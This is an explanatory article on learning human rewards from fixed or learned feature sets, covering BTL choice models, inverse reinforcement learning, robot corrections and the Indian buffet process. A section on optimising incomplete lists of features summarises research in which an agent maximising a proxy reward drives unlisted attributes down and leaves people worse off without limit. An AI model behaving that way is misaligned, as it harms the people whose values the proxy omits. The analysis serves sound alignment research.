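# Fixed and nonparametric feature sets in learning human rewards and preferences

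## What it means to learn a reward from features

Reward learning means inferring what a person wants from what they choose or do. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. For single choices, economists and psychologists call this number utility. Roboticists use reward learning to teach robots tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify, and developers of language models use it to train the models on people's judgements of the models' answers.

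Most methods use features, which are properties of an option (a trip, a film, a language model's answer) or of a state of the world. For highway driving, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) suggests features such as whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. Usually a designer chooses the features before seeing any data, and the algorithm learns only how much weight to give each one. This predetermined list is called a fixed feature basis. Nonparametric methods infer the features as well. They are called nonparametric because the number of parameters is not set in advance and can grow with the data.

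### The linear form

The standard way to turn features into a reward is to add them up:

$$r = \Phi w$$

Here $\Phi$ (phi) is a table with one row for each option or state and one column for each feature, $w$ is a list with one weight per feature, and $r$ is the resulting list of rewards. The rest of this section uses an invented example with three trips and two yes-or-no features.

| Trip | By the sea (weight 1.2) | Direct flight (weight 0.5) | Reward |
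|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Naples | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Vienna | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The ones and zeros are $\Phi$, and the numbers in the column headings are $w$. "Linear" means that the sea adds 1.2 whether or not there is a direct flight. Features can also be measurements. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and the features include its distance from a laptop and how upright the cup is. This linear form is more than twenty years old in the field and still commonly used.

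### Rewards from paired choices

Nobody observes the rewards. What a researcher observes is that a person, offered Naples and Vienna, took Naples. The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model connects the two:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The reward for Naples is 0.7 higher than the reward for Vienna, so the probability of preferring Naples is $1/(1 + e^{-0.7})$, or about 0.67. This probability would be 0.5 if the rewards were equal, and it approaches 1 as the difference grows.

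*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the BTL formula to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice. The axiom implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, so Naples beats Vienna at about 2 to 1 whether or not Lisbon is on the list. Odds also multiply along a chain, so Lisbon, which beats Naples at 1.65 to 1, must beat Vienna at about 3.3 to 1. People violate these restrictions, so *A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features* (Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen, 2006) uses elimination by aspects, the psychologist Amos Tversky's model of choice, which contains BTL as a special case.

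To learn from many choices, the simplest method picks the reward that maximizes the likelihood, which is the product of the choices' probabilities under that reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same procedure for language models. Annotators compare two answers to a prompt, and a reward model is fitted to their choices using the BTL formula. When the reward is linear, this is a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, so anything the options share cancels. Lisbon and Vienna both have direct flights, for example, so a choice between them gives information only about the weight on the sea. Similarly, adding 10 to every reward in the table would not change any prediction.

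### Rewards from behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour is harder than inferring it from a choice between trips, because an action can be worth taking for what it leads to. Researchers model this setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary planning works out how to act from a known reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from known behaviour and a known environment.

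In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem a likelihood. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$: the reward of the present state, plus the discounted reward to expect afterwards if the person acts as well as possible from then on. Then

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{e^{\eta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\eta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

where $\eta$ (eta) expresses how reliably the person picks good actions. Suppose a driver stands at a junction, with a discount factor of 0.9. The left road has a reward of 1, and the trip ends there. The right road has a reward of 0 but leads on to a place with a reward of 2. The junction itself has none. Left is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and right is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 1.62$. With $\eta = 1$ the driver turns right with probability 0.67, and with $\eta = 5$ with probability 0.97. For two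 actions the formula is BTL again, with long-run value in place of reward.

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and follows the same rule throughout, so the probabilities of the separate actions multiply. Their method requires a lot of computation because changing the reward of one state can alter the value of actions everywhere, and each candidate reward function requires solving a separate planning problem.

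### Prior, posterior and sampling

A short record of behaviour rarely points to one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which a person keeps returning to the same few states, and a reward at any one of three of them would explain the behaviour. Bayesian methods therefore assign a probability to every candidate reward function. The prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned before seeing the data, makes assumptions about the person explicit. If most states probably do not matter, the prior can concentrate each state's reward near zero. Merker and colleagues set the prior separately for each feature's weight. It is narrow where earlier demonstrations determined the weight well, flat where they determined it badly, and concentrated near zero where a language model classes the feature as irrelevant to the task. In simulation this beat the standard method by up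 to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions, which is when a prior would be expected to matter most.

The posterior is the prior updated on the data, and by Bayes' theorem it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Suppose two hypotheses about our traveller are equally probable at first: the sea has a weight of 1.2, or it has a weight of 0. The traveller then picks Lisbon over Vienna four times in a row. Each of those choices has a probability of 0.77 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so the posterior probability that the sea matters rises to 0.85. If the traveller then picks Vienna once, it falls to 0.72. *Preference Construction* (2025) considers it a main advantage of the Bayesian approach that a person's lapse can lower the probability of the true model but cannot rule it out.

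With two hypotheses, the posterior can be calculated by hand. With continuous weights or unknown features, there are too many candidates to add up prior times likelihood over all of them, so the usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling. In the common Metropolis-Hastings version, the sampler starts from one candidate and repeatedly proposes a random change. It accepts any change that raises the posterior, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old (with a correction if the proposals favour one direction). This ratio is easy to compute because the unknown total cancels. After the four Lisbon choices, a sampler at "the sea matters" moves to "it does not" with probability 0.18, and always moves in the other direction. In the long run it spends 85 per cent of its steps at "the sea matters", which matches the posterior probability.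 For nonparametric models, the proposed changes include adding or dropping a feature.

### Four tasks under one name

Researchers call several different things feature learning, and success at one of them is poor evidence of success at another.

Weighting starts with a fixed list of features. Abbeel and Ng's driving example does this, as does the linear reward model for language models, whose features are the entries of a vector that the network computes for each prompt and answer. Liu and colleagues give the vector's length as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3, both older models. The features in a fixed list can also be described in words. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses five dimensions, such as style and tone, each with five named sub-features, and has a language model label which ones probably influenced an annotator's choice.

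A long feature list will include features that do not matter to the person whose reward is being learned, and selection means finding out which ones. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 64 regions with one feature per region, where each region had only a one-in-ten chance of carrying any reward. They ran it once with all 64 features and once with only the features of regions that carried reward. The second run required knowing in advance which features mattered. Merker and colleagues make selection part of the learning method by using a prior concentrated at zero, which comes close to deleting a feature.

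Sometimes a weighted sum cannot express the reward even when the list contains the right features. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) simulates a driver who likes speed but slows down near police vehicles. No pair of weights on "fast" and "near police" produces this pattern, because the weight on speed is the same everywhere. Adding a third feature, "fast and near police", with a large negative weight solves the problem. Choi and Kim call the designer's yes-or-no features atomic and logical combinations of them composite. Their method searches for composite features and also selects among the atomic ones, using a switch that can turn each one off. But no combination can supply information that is missing from the designer's atomic features.

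Discovering means searching for features that nobody listed. Görür and colleagues infer the whole table of ones and zeros using only counts of how often each option beat each other option. The columns have no names, so a reader has to guess what each one stands for from the options that share it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, ask a person to teach the missing feature directly, for instance by guiding a robot arm from just above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from preference data for language models. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An earlier version of that work, *Learning interpretable descriptions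 of human preferences*, describes how the autoencoder supplies candidate features from the text of the answers and a separate step selects those that predict what raters prefer.

### What the features are, and how many

A method can leave open what the features are, how many there are, or both. People confuse the two because the best-known nonparametric models leave both open, usually with the Indian buffet process, a prior that allows any number of features but makes a small number more likely. Training a neural reward model end to end adjusts the whole network along with the final weights, so it can change what the features represent, but the width of a layer fixes their number. When features are selected from a list, each candidate's meaning is fixed and the data determine how many are kept.

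| Approach | Tasks | What the features are | How many there are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Weighting | Fixed | Fixed |
| Merker and colleagues | Selecting, weighting | Fixed | Open, up to the length of the list |
| End-to-end reward models, as in Liu and colleagues | Discovering (implicitly), weighting | Open | Fixed by the network |
| Bobu and colleagues | Discovering, weighting | Open; a person demonstrates each one | Grows as the person teaches |
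| Choi and Kim | Selecting, combining, weighting | Open within combinations of atomic features | Open |
| Görür and colleagues | Discovering, weighting | Open | Open |
| Movva and colleagues | Discovering, selecting | Open | Dictionary size fixed; number kept open |

Choi and Kim's feature set is "open" only in a qualified sense, because the number of possible composite features is finite. Each atomic feature can enter a combination as it is, enter it negated, or stay out, so $M$ atomic features allow at most $3^M$ composites. Their highway test had 31 atomic features, which allow at most about 618 trillion composites. No designer could list that many, so treating the number as unlimited makes little difference.

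### Prediction and what the person cares about

Good predictions do not show that a model that infers its own features has learned what the person cares about. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method performs nearly as well as the expert it watches, but noted that it need not recover the expert's reward. It only has to match the expert's discounted feature totals, because two ways of acting with the same totals earn the same reward under any weights. Görür and colleagues likewise note that several different feature tables can produce the same choice probabilities, so the true table may not be identifiable even from unlimited choice data. The options people compare also tend to differ in many respects at once, which leaves it unclear what drove the choice, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) observe in *From Weights to Words*.

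Suppose that, in the trips example, Lisbon and Naples are warm in November and Vienna is cold. "Warm" then has the same column in $\Phi$ as "by the sea", and no number of choices among these three trips can show which one the traveller cares about. A model that has learned the column predicts those choices equally well under either name. The difference matters when the traveller chooses between Vienna and a November week on the Baltic coast with no direct flight. The probability of choosing the Baltic is 0.67 if the column meant the sea and 0.38 if it meant warmth.

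## Fixed feature bases and the cost of a missing feature

A fixed feature basis is a list of features that a designer chooses in advance, and it may omit the real reason for a person's choice. For example, a list for predicting where a traveller wants to go might include "by the sea" but not "warm", when the traveller is looking for warmth. Designers still use fixed bases because a short, well-chosen list makes rewards much easier to learn.

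### What a short list buys

With a fixed basis of $k$ features, the learner considers only weighted sums of those features. The person's true reward $R^*$ may not have this form. In general

$$R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s) + \rho(s)$$

where $\phi(s)$ lists the features' values in state $s$, $w^*$ lists their weights, and the residual $\rho$ (rho) is whatever the features leave out. The basis is complete for this person if some choice of weights makes the residual zero in every state. Even if a neural network replaces the weighted sum, as Bobu and colleagues note in their 2022 work, the choice of features limits which rewards the learner can represent.

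The same limit is what saves data. Suppose someone guides a robot arm around a laptop once. The person may care about the laptop, or about keeping the cup upright, or may just like curved paths. A flexible network has to consider all of these explanations, while a basis without a feature for curvature rules out the last one immediately. Abbeel and Ng give a number of demonstrations that is enough for their method:

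$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

$\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, and $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ is the acceptable loss as a share of the largest possible total reward. For a loss of one tenth and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 100,000 demonstrations with 64 features and about 6,600 with 6. These are worst-case figures, but robots with two or three features can usefully adjust a weight after a single push.

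The weights are also easy to interpret. If the sea has a weight of 1.2 and a direct flight has a weight of 0.5, the traveller would give up the direct flight for the sea, and a designer who finds this implausible knows which feature to check.

Finally, choices determine the weights if the features vary independently. Under the BTL model, the log-odds of a choice equal the weighted difference between the options' features. In the trips example, Naples beats Vienna with log-odds of 0.7, which is the sea's weight minus the flight's weight. Lisbon beats Vienna with log-odds of 1.2, which is the sea's weight alone. These two choice rates determine both weights. In general, finding $k$ weights requires $k$ comparisons with linearly independent feature differences. If two features always rise and fall together, a learner can recover only a combination of their weights from choices, wherever its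 features come from.

### Matching an expert's features

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm relies on the basis even more heavily, because it matches the expert's discounted feature totals and never needs the right weights. The average totals for a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state, are its feature expectations:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

A policy's expected total reward is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so if its expected feature totals $\mu(\pi)$ are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its expected total reward is too, for any weights $w$ of length at most 1.

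The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then plans the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above $\epsilon$. A designer can then pick one of the resulting policies by hand, or the algorithm can mix them so that the mixture's feature totals are as close as possible to the expert's.

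An invented motorway has two features, "in the right lane" and "in the left lane". With a discount factor of 0.9, their totals add up to 10. The expert's totals are (6, 4). The algorithm starts with a policy that always drives on the right, with totals of (10, 0). The expert beats this policy by the most when the weights reward the left lane and penalise the right. The best policy for those weights always drives on the left, with totals of (0, 10). No weights now make the expert better than both policies, so the algorithm stops. Before each journey, it picks the right-lane policy with probability 0.6 and the left-lane policy with probability 0.4, which matches the expert's totals on average.

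But the expert was changing lanes to overtake lorries. Although the mixed policy does as well as the expert on the two features, it never changes lanes, so it would drive into the first slow lorry in its path.

Abbeel and Ng bound the extra loss that an incomplete basis can cause. The bound depends on the residual, which is the part of the true reward that the features cannot express. The expert's total reward and the policy's total can each be off by the largest residual in any state at every step, so the extra loss is at most twice that residual, as a share of the largest possible total reward. If the largest residual is 0.01, the extra loss is at most 2 per cent of that total. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the missing features have little effect on the reward. If a crash has a reward of −1, the lowest that Abbeel and Ng allow, and the basis leaves crashes out, the bound permits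 any loss.

### A missing feature that leaves no misfit

A learner can predict choices correctly even when its basis is missing a feature that matters. Suppose that a commuter's true utility for a route is its speed plus 2 times its safety. In the data, every extra unit of speed comes with 0.8 units less safety, and the designer's basis contains only speed. An extra unit of speed changes the commuter's utility by $1 - 2 \times 0.8 = -0.6$, so the learner infers a weight of −0.6 for speed. It predicts that the commuter will choose a route that is one unit faster with probability $1/(1 + e^{0.6})$, or 0.354, which is the true probability. Its predictions are also correct for every other pair in the data, because a route that is $d$ units faster is always $0.6d$ units worse.

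Then a tunnel opens that is one unit faster than the old road and just as safe. The commuter takes it with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.731. The learner still predicts 0.354 because it has fitted a negative weight to speed, even though the commuter likes speed.

The omission becomes visible if the data contain both kinds of pair. Suppose half the choices are between routes that trade speed for safety and half are between equally safe routes, and the two routes always differ by one unit of speed. A learner whose only feature is speed has to make the same prediction for both kinds. Its best weight is 0.17, which gives the faster route a probability of 0.543.

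| Pair of routes | True probability of choosing the faster one | Prediction after training on trade-offs only | Prediction after training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster one is 0.8 less safe | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.543 |
| Equally safe | 0.731 | 0.354 | 0.543 |

If the commuter chooses between each pair of routes many times, two pairs with the same difference in speed will have visibly very different choice rates. But if each pair comes up only once, the record shows only that the commuter picks the faster route 54 per cent of the time, as a nearly indifferent person with no interest in safety would. Detecting a missing feature therefore requires variation in that feature and enough repetition or structure in the data to distinguish the misfit from noise.

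### Optimising an incomplete list

A wrong prediction about a tunnel does limited harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study when an agent that optimises an incomplete list of features can make a person worse off without limit.

In their model, the state of the world consists of $L$ attributes, the features the person cares about. The person's utility $U$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. A state $s$ is feasible if it satisfies the resource constraint $C(s) \le 0$. $C$ also increases with every attribute, so more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives the agent a proxy utility that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and increases with each of them. The agent changes the world gradually, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible.

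Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose these two each start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. As the agent moves resources to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same kind of eventual loss for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

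For the loss to be unlimited, two conditions must hold. First, for every level of utility $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Second, for any given level of utility, some attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall low enough for the agent to eventually push utility below that level.

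The proof works for any utility level $u$. The feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, lowering an attribute that the proxy ignores frees resources, because $C$ increases with every attribute, and the agent can use them to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so its utility must be below $u$. An agent that pursues the highest possible proxy value must therefore also push utility below $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse: if the compactness condition fails, an agent can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

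They show that diminishing returns are enough for compactness if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use. For example, suppose the proxy includes $x$ but not $y$, with $x + y \le 10$ and $U = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}$. Moving from $(2, 8)$ to $(5, 5)$ improves utility from −0.14 to −0.01. But the agent continues to $(10, 0)$, where utility is −1, then to $(15, -5)$, where it is −148, and to $(20, -10)$, where it is about −22,000. If $y$ could not go below zero, utility would stop falling at −1.

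### What a critic can reject

The assumption that every attribute competes for the same resources seems the easiest to reject. If safer roads also made traffic faster, an agent could not gain speed by making roads more dangerous, and the exchange in the proof would fail. Many omitted attributes compete with listed ones, but a designer would need to check this case by case.

A critic can also deny that attributes can fall so far. In the recommender example, the limit on the sum of squares keeps every attribute between −10 and 10, so over-optimisation does harm but can never push utility below −20. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, not how soon the losses begin. In both numerical examples the agent helps at first, and a person who stopped it in time would be better off.

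The result also does not apply directly to every learned reward. It assumes that the proxy increases with each listed attribute, as a sensible designer's proxy would, but the commuter's learned reward decreases with speed. Abbeel and Ng's bounded loss is consistent with the theorem too, because they limit the true reward in every state and their agent matches the expert's feature totals instead of maximizing a proxy.

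*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy. According to the paper, the proxy constructed in the proof is not particularly natural, and natural proxies that meet a strict enough condition are expected to be well aligned. The proof shows only that a catastrophic proxy is possible, which is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion, which covers every incomplete proxy in their setting.

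A complete list of features would not remove the danger either, because the designer can still assign the wrong value to a state they know about. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy reward is correct everywhere except at one state, which is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Giving that state a twentieth of the goal's reward can be enough to make the agent stay there forever, because reaching the goal sends it back to a long stretch with no reward.

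### A very long list

To reduce the risk of omitting a feature that matters, a designer could list every feature anyone can think of and use the data to determine which ones matter. A sparsity penalty helps by subtracting an amount proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values from the log-likelihood, so that features that add little to the fit get a weight of zero. In ordinary linear regression with this penalty, the data required grow roughly with the number of features that matter times the logarithm of the list's length, so a long list is practical as long as the features are not too strongly correlated. The data required by Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which involves no such penalty, grow slightly faster than the length of the list.

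The commuter's data are a bad case for the penalty. Suppose the designer adds safety to the basis. Any pair of weights that satisfies

$$w_{\text{speed}} - 0.8\,w_{\text{safety}} = -0.6$$

fits perfectly. The true weights, 1 and 2, have a total size of 3. Weights of −0.6 and 0 have a total size of only 0.6, which is the smallest possible, so the penalty removes safety and restores the original mistake. The outcome even depends on the units. On a scale ten times finer, each unit of speed would cost 8 units of safety, and the penalty would keep safety with a weight of 0.075 and drop speed. The prediction for the equally safe tunnel would then be 0.5, which is still wrong.

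Language models can easily draft a long list of candidate features from a description of the task. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use a language model to narrow the list instead, because their method compares every possible subset of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and 30 have over a billion. A shorter list also avoids wasting the person's attention on questions about irrelevant features.

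They also describe how having the right feature on the list does not help if the person never demonstrates it. A person guiding a robot arm past a laptop may pass it at a different distance each time because the distance does not matter, or because keeping the cup upright took all of their attention. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, and a sparsity penalty would make the problem worse by setting the laptop's weight to zero in both.

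### Less trust in input the basis cannot explain

A robot can learn less from input that its features explain badly, instead of extending its list of features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) starts with the example of a robot arm carrying a cup too close to a person. The person pushes the arm away, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push happens to lower the arm a little, so a standard learner infers that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

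Their method compares the effort of the push with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Let $u_H$ be the person's push, $u^*$ the smallest push with the same effect on the features, and $d$ the number of dimensions in which a person can push. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{d}{2\left(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Suppose a person pushes in two dimensions, with a force of 4 sideways and 1 downwards. A downward push of 1 alone would have lowered the cup just as much, so $\hat\beta = 2/(2 \times 16)$, or about 0.06. If the sideways force were only 0.5, $\hat\beta$ would be 4. A low value suggests the person was trying to change something other than the cup's height. The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the correction concerned a known feature, using earlier pushes whose purpose the experimenters knew. The lower this probability,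 the less the robot changes its weights.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to full demonstrations. The robot calculates a joint posterior over the weights and $\beta$. Like $\eta$ in Ramachandran and Amir's formula, $\beta$ expresses how closely the person's behaviour follows the weights. If every set of weights explains the demonstrations only with a low $\beta$, the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

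Twelve people then guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's basis contained only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, the robot became highly confident in the right weights after 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, it had low confidence in every set of weights, which was correct because its basis had no feature for distance from the person. The experimenters then moved the person but kept the arm's start and end points, and some paths around the person now also avoided the laptop. From these paths, the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop.

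This is the same problem as in the commuter example, but on a real robot. The commuter's choices exactly match those of a slightly indecisive person who likes slow roads, so the estimate detects no misfit. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to matter more in richer models, where some wrong hypothesis can nearly always explain a few demonstrations. They suggest collecting more varied data. The paths that avoided the person but not the laptop did lower the robot's overall confidence.

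The method also raises false alarms, because it cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people move. The robot's table feature, for example, added up the cup's distance from the table along the path, so the best possible demonstration moved the cup straight down to the table and then sideways. People lowered the cup gradually instead, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt at any objective, even though the basis contained the right feature.

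In a separate study with 12 participants, the robot learned from corrections as it worked. When its basis lacked the relevant feature, estimating $\beta$ brought its behaviour significantly closer to the target ($p = 0.001$). When the feature was present, the estimate made no significant difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task correctly or on understanding what they wanted. This is as one would expect, since ignoring a correction prevents unintended learning but does not teach the robot what the person wants.

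In 2026 Merker and colleagues replaced the single $\beta$ with one for each feature:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i w_i \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\tau$ (tau) is a path and $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along it. If a person paid no attention to a feature, its $\beta_i$ is near zero and the demonstrations reveal nothing about its weight. A robot can then trust a demonstration about the cup's angle and disregard it about the laptop. However, each $\beta_i$ belongs to a feature on the list, so the change does not help with features that nobody listed.

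### Asking the person to teach the feature

A robot that detects a misfit can also ask for help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the person replaces the proxy at regular intervals, gives some support for this. Each time, the person chooses the $J$ attributes in which a unit of resources would currently bring the most utility. If the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, every round makes the person better off until the most valuable attributes are equally worth improving. But the person has to know which attributes to choose, and the agent must have a feature for each.

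Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, give a procedure for creating a new feature:

1. When a person corrects the robot, the robot estimates $\beta$. If it is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual.
2. If it is below the threshold, the robot asks for several feature traces. To give one, the person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to a state where it is weak, for example away from the laptop.
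3. The robot trains a small neural network to output the feature's value in any state and adds it to the basis with a weight of zero.
4. It returns to the original correction, updates the weights with the larger basis, and plans a new path.

The network learns from comparisons between states. Within a trace, each earlier state should have a higher value than each later one, and a BTL formula allows for occasional mistakes. The starting states of different traces should have equal values, and so should the final states. The average trace in the experiments had 39 states, which gives 741 comparisons, so ten traces give more than 7,000. A demonstration of the whole task provides much less information about any single feature because it reflects all the features and their weights at once.

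Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with six features, including distance from the table, the angle of the cup, and distance from a person. An expert gave the traces, and the experimenters compared the learned features with the true ones in 10,000 states, many of them far from any trace. All six learned features were much more accurate than an untrained network, and errors generally fell with more traces. The least accurate was a feature that penalised passing between two objects. The networks also had trouble when their input included both positions and orientations, because of accidental correlations, so the experimenters gave them only one or the other and in that respect still chose what the robot could learn.

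The next experiment tested whether the new features improved the learned rewards. In each of three tasks, the true reward depended equally on one known and one unknown feature. The comparison method trained a neural network on whole demonstrations and also had access to the known features. Given as many traces as the comparison method had demonstrations, feature teaching produced more accurate rewards in all three tasks. Its errors also fell steadily with more data, while the comparison method's did not.

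Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were far better than untrained ones and did not differ significantly from the expert's ($p = 0.096$), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built on these features were still more accurate than those of the comparison method, which used an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot. All the participants had technical backgrounds. The experimenters told them which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether people can work out which feature a robot lacks. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. In 2022 they extended the method to teaching every feature from scratch. It still beat the comparison method most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices taught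 the features.

The 2026 work by Merker and colleagues changes what prompts the robot to ask. The robot measures how much each listed feature varies across demonstrations. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady, so large variation suggests that they either don't care about it or overlooked it. What counts as large depends on the feature, so the robot compares the variation with simulations in which an agent does or does not optimise that feature. It then tells the person which features it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, this method recovered the reward significantly better than asking random questions or passively collecting more data. *Asking Smarter Questions*, also by Merker and colleagues, uses the same signal to choose which pairs of paths a person should compare.

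These questions do not depend on a misfit, so they can correct mistakes that a low $\beta$ would not reveal. But they only concern features already on the list. Feature Expansive Reward Learning can add an unlisted feature, but only after the robot receives a correction that its existing features cannot explain. The commuter's basis lacks safety, and speed alone explains every choice, so neither method would lead to a question about safety.

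## The Indian buffet process as a prior over features

The commuter's learner could not add safety because its list of features was fixed. A Bayesian model can treat the list as unknown, but it needs a prior over every table of features that might describe the options, including tables with more columns than anyone has thought of. Ghahramani and Griffiths (2005) introduced the Indian buffet process (IBP) as such a prior. A draw from the IBP is a table of ones and zeros with a fixed number of rows and no limit on the number of columns. The name refers to London restaurants whose lunchtime buffets seem to offer infinitely many dishes. Each row is a customer, each column is a dish, and a one means the customer took the dish.

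### Filling in the table

The IBP has one setting, the concentration parameter $\alpha$ (alpha), and fills in the table one row at a time. Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, give the rule:

1. The first row gets Poisson($\alpha$) features.
2. Row $i$ takes each existing feature with probability $m/i$, where $m$ is the number of earlier rows that have it.
3. Row $i$ then adds Poisson($\alpha/i$) features that no earlier row has.

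Poisson($\lambda$) is a random count with mean $\lambda$, which equals $n$ with probability $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^n/n!$.

Here is one run with $\alpha = 2$ for the three trips from before and a fourth, to Gdańsk on the Baltic coast.

- Lisbon draws from Poisson(2) and gets two features, A and B.
- Naples takes A and B with probability 1/2 each. It takes A and leaves B. It then draws from Poisson(1) and adds one new feature, C.
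- Vienna takes A with probability 2/3, because two earlier trips have it, and takes B and C with probability 1/3 each. It takes only B. Its draw from Poisson(2/3) is zero, so it adds nothing.
- Gdańsk takes A and B with probability 2/4 each and C with probability 1/4. It takes only A, and its draw from Poisson(1/2) adds one new feature, D.

| Trip | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
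| Naples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vienna | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gdańsk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These draws are hand-picked so that A matches "by the sea" and B matches "direct flight". The process doesn't depend on what the rows represent, so this table would be just as probable if they were films instead of trips. Only data can make one table more plausible than another with the same pattern of counts.

### The limit of a finite model

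The rule looks arbitrary, but it follows from an ordinary model with $K$ features when $K$ goes to infinity. In the finite model, feature $k$ has its own probability $\pi_k$, and each row has the feature with that probability, independently of the other rows. The probabilities come from a beta distribution, a standard prior for numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_k \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha/K,\ 1), \qquad z_{ik} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\pi_k)$$

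where $z_{ik}$ is the entry in row $i$ and column $k$. This prior makes most features very rare. With $\alpha = 2$ and $K = 100$, about 91 of the 100 features have a probability below 1 per cent, and only one or two have a probability above a half.

Suppose that $m$ of the first $i-1$ rows have a feature. Averaging over the unknown $\pi_k$, the probability that row $i$ has it too is

$$\frac{m + \alpha/K}{i + \alpha/K}$$

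As $K$ grows, this approaches $m/i$, which is step 2 of the rule. For an empty column, $m$ is zero, so the probability approaches zero. But there are nearly $K$ empty columns, so the expected number that row $i$ fills approaches $\alpha/i$. Each is filled independently with a very small probability, so in the limit the number filled follows a Poisson distribution, which is step 3.

In the finite model, the expected number of features per row is $\alpha/(1 + \alpha/K)$, which stays below $\alpha$ however many columns $K$ there are. For $\alpha = 2$, it is 1.33 with four columns, 1.96 with 100, and 2 in the limit.

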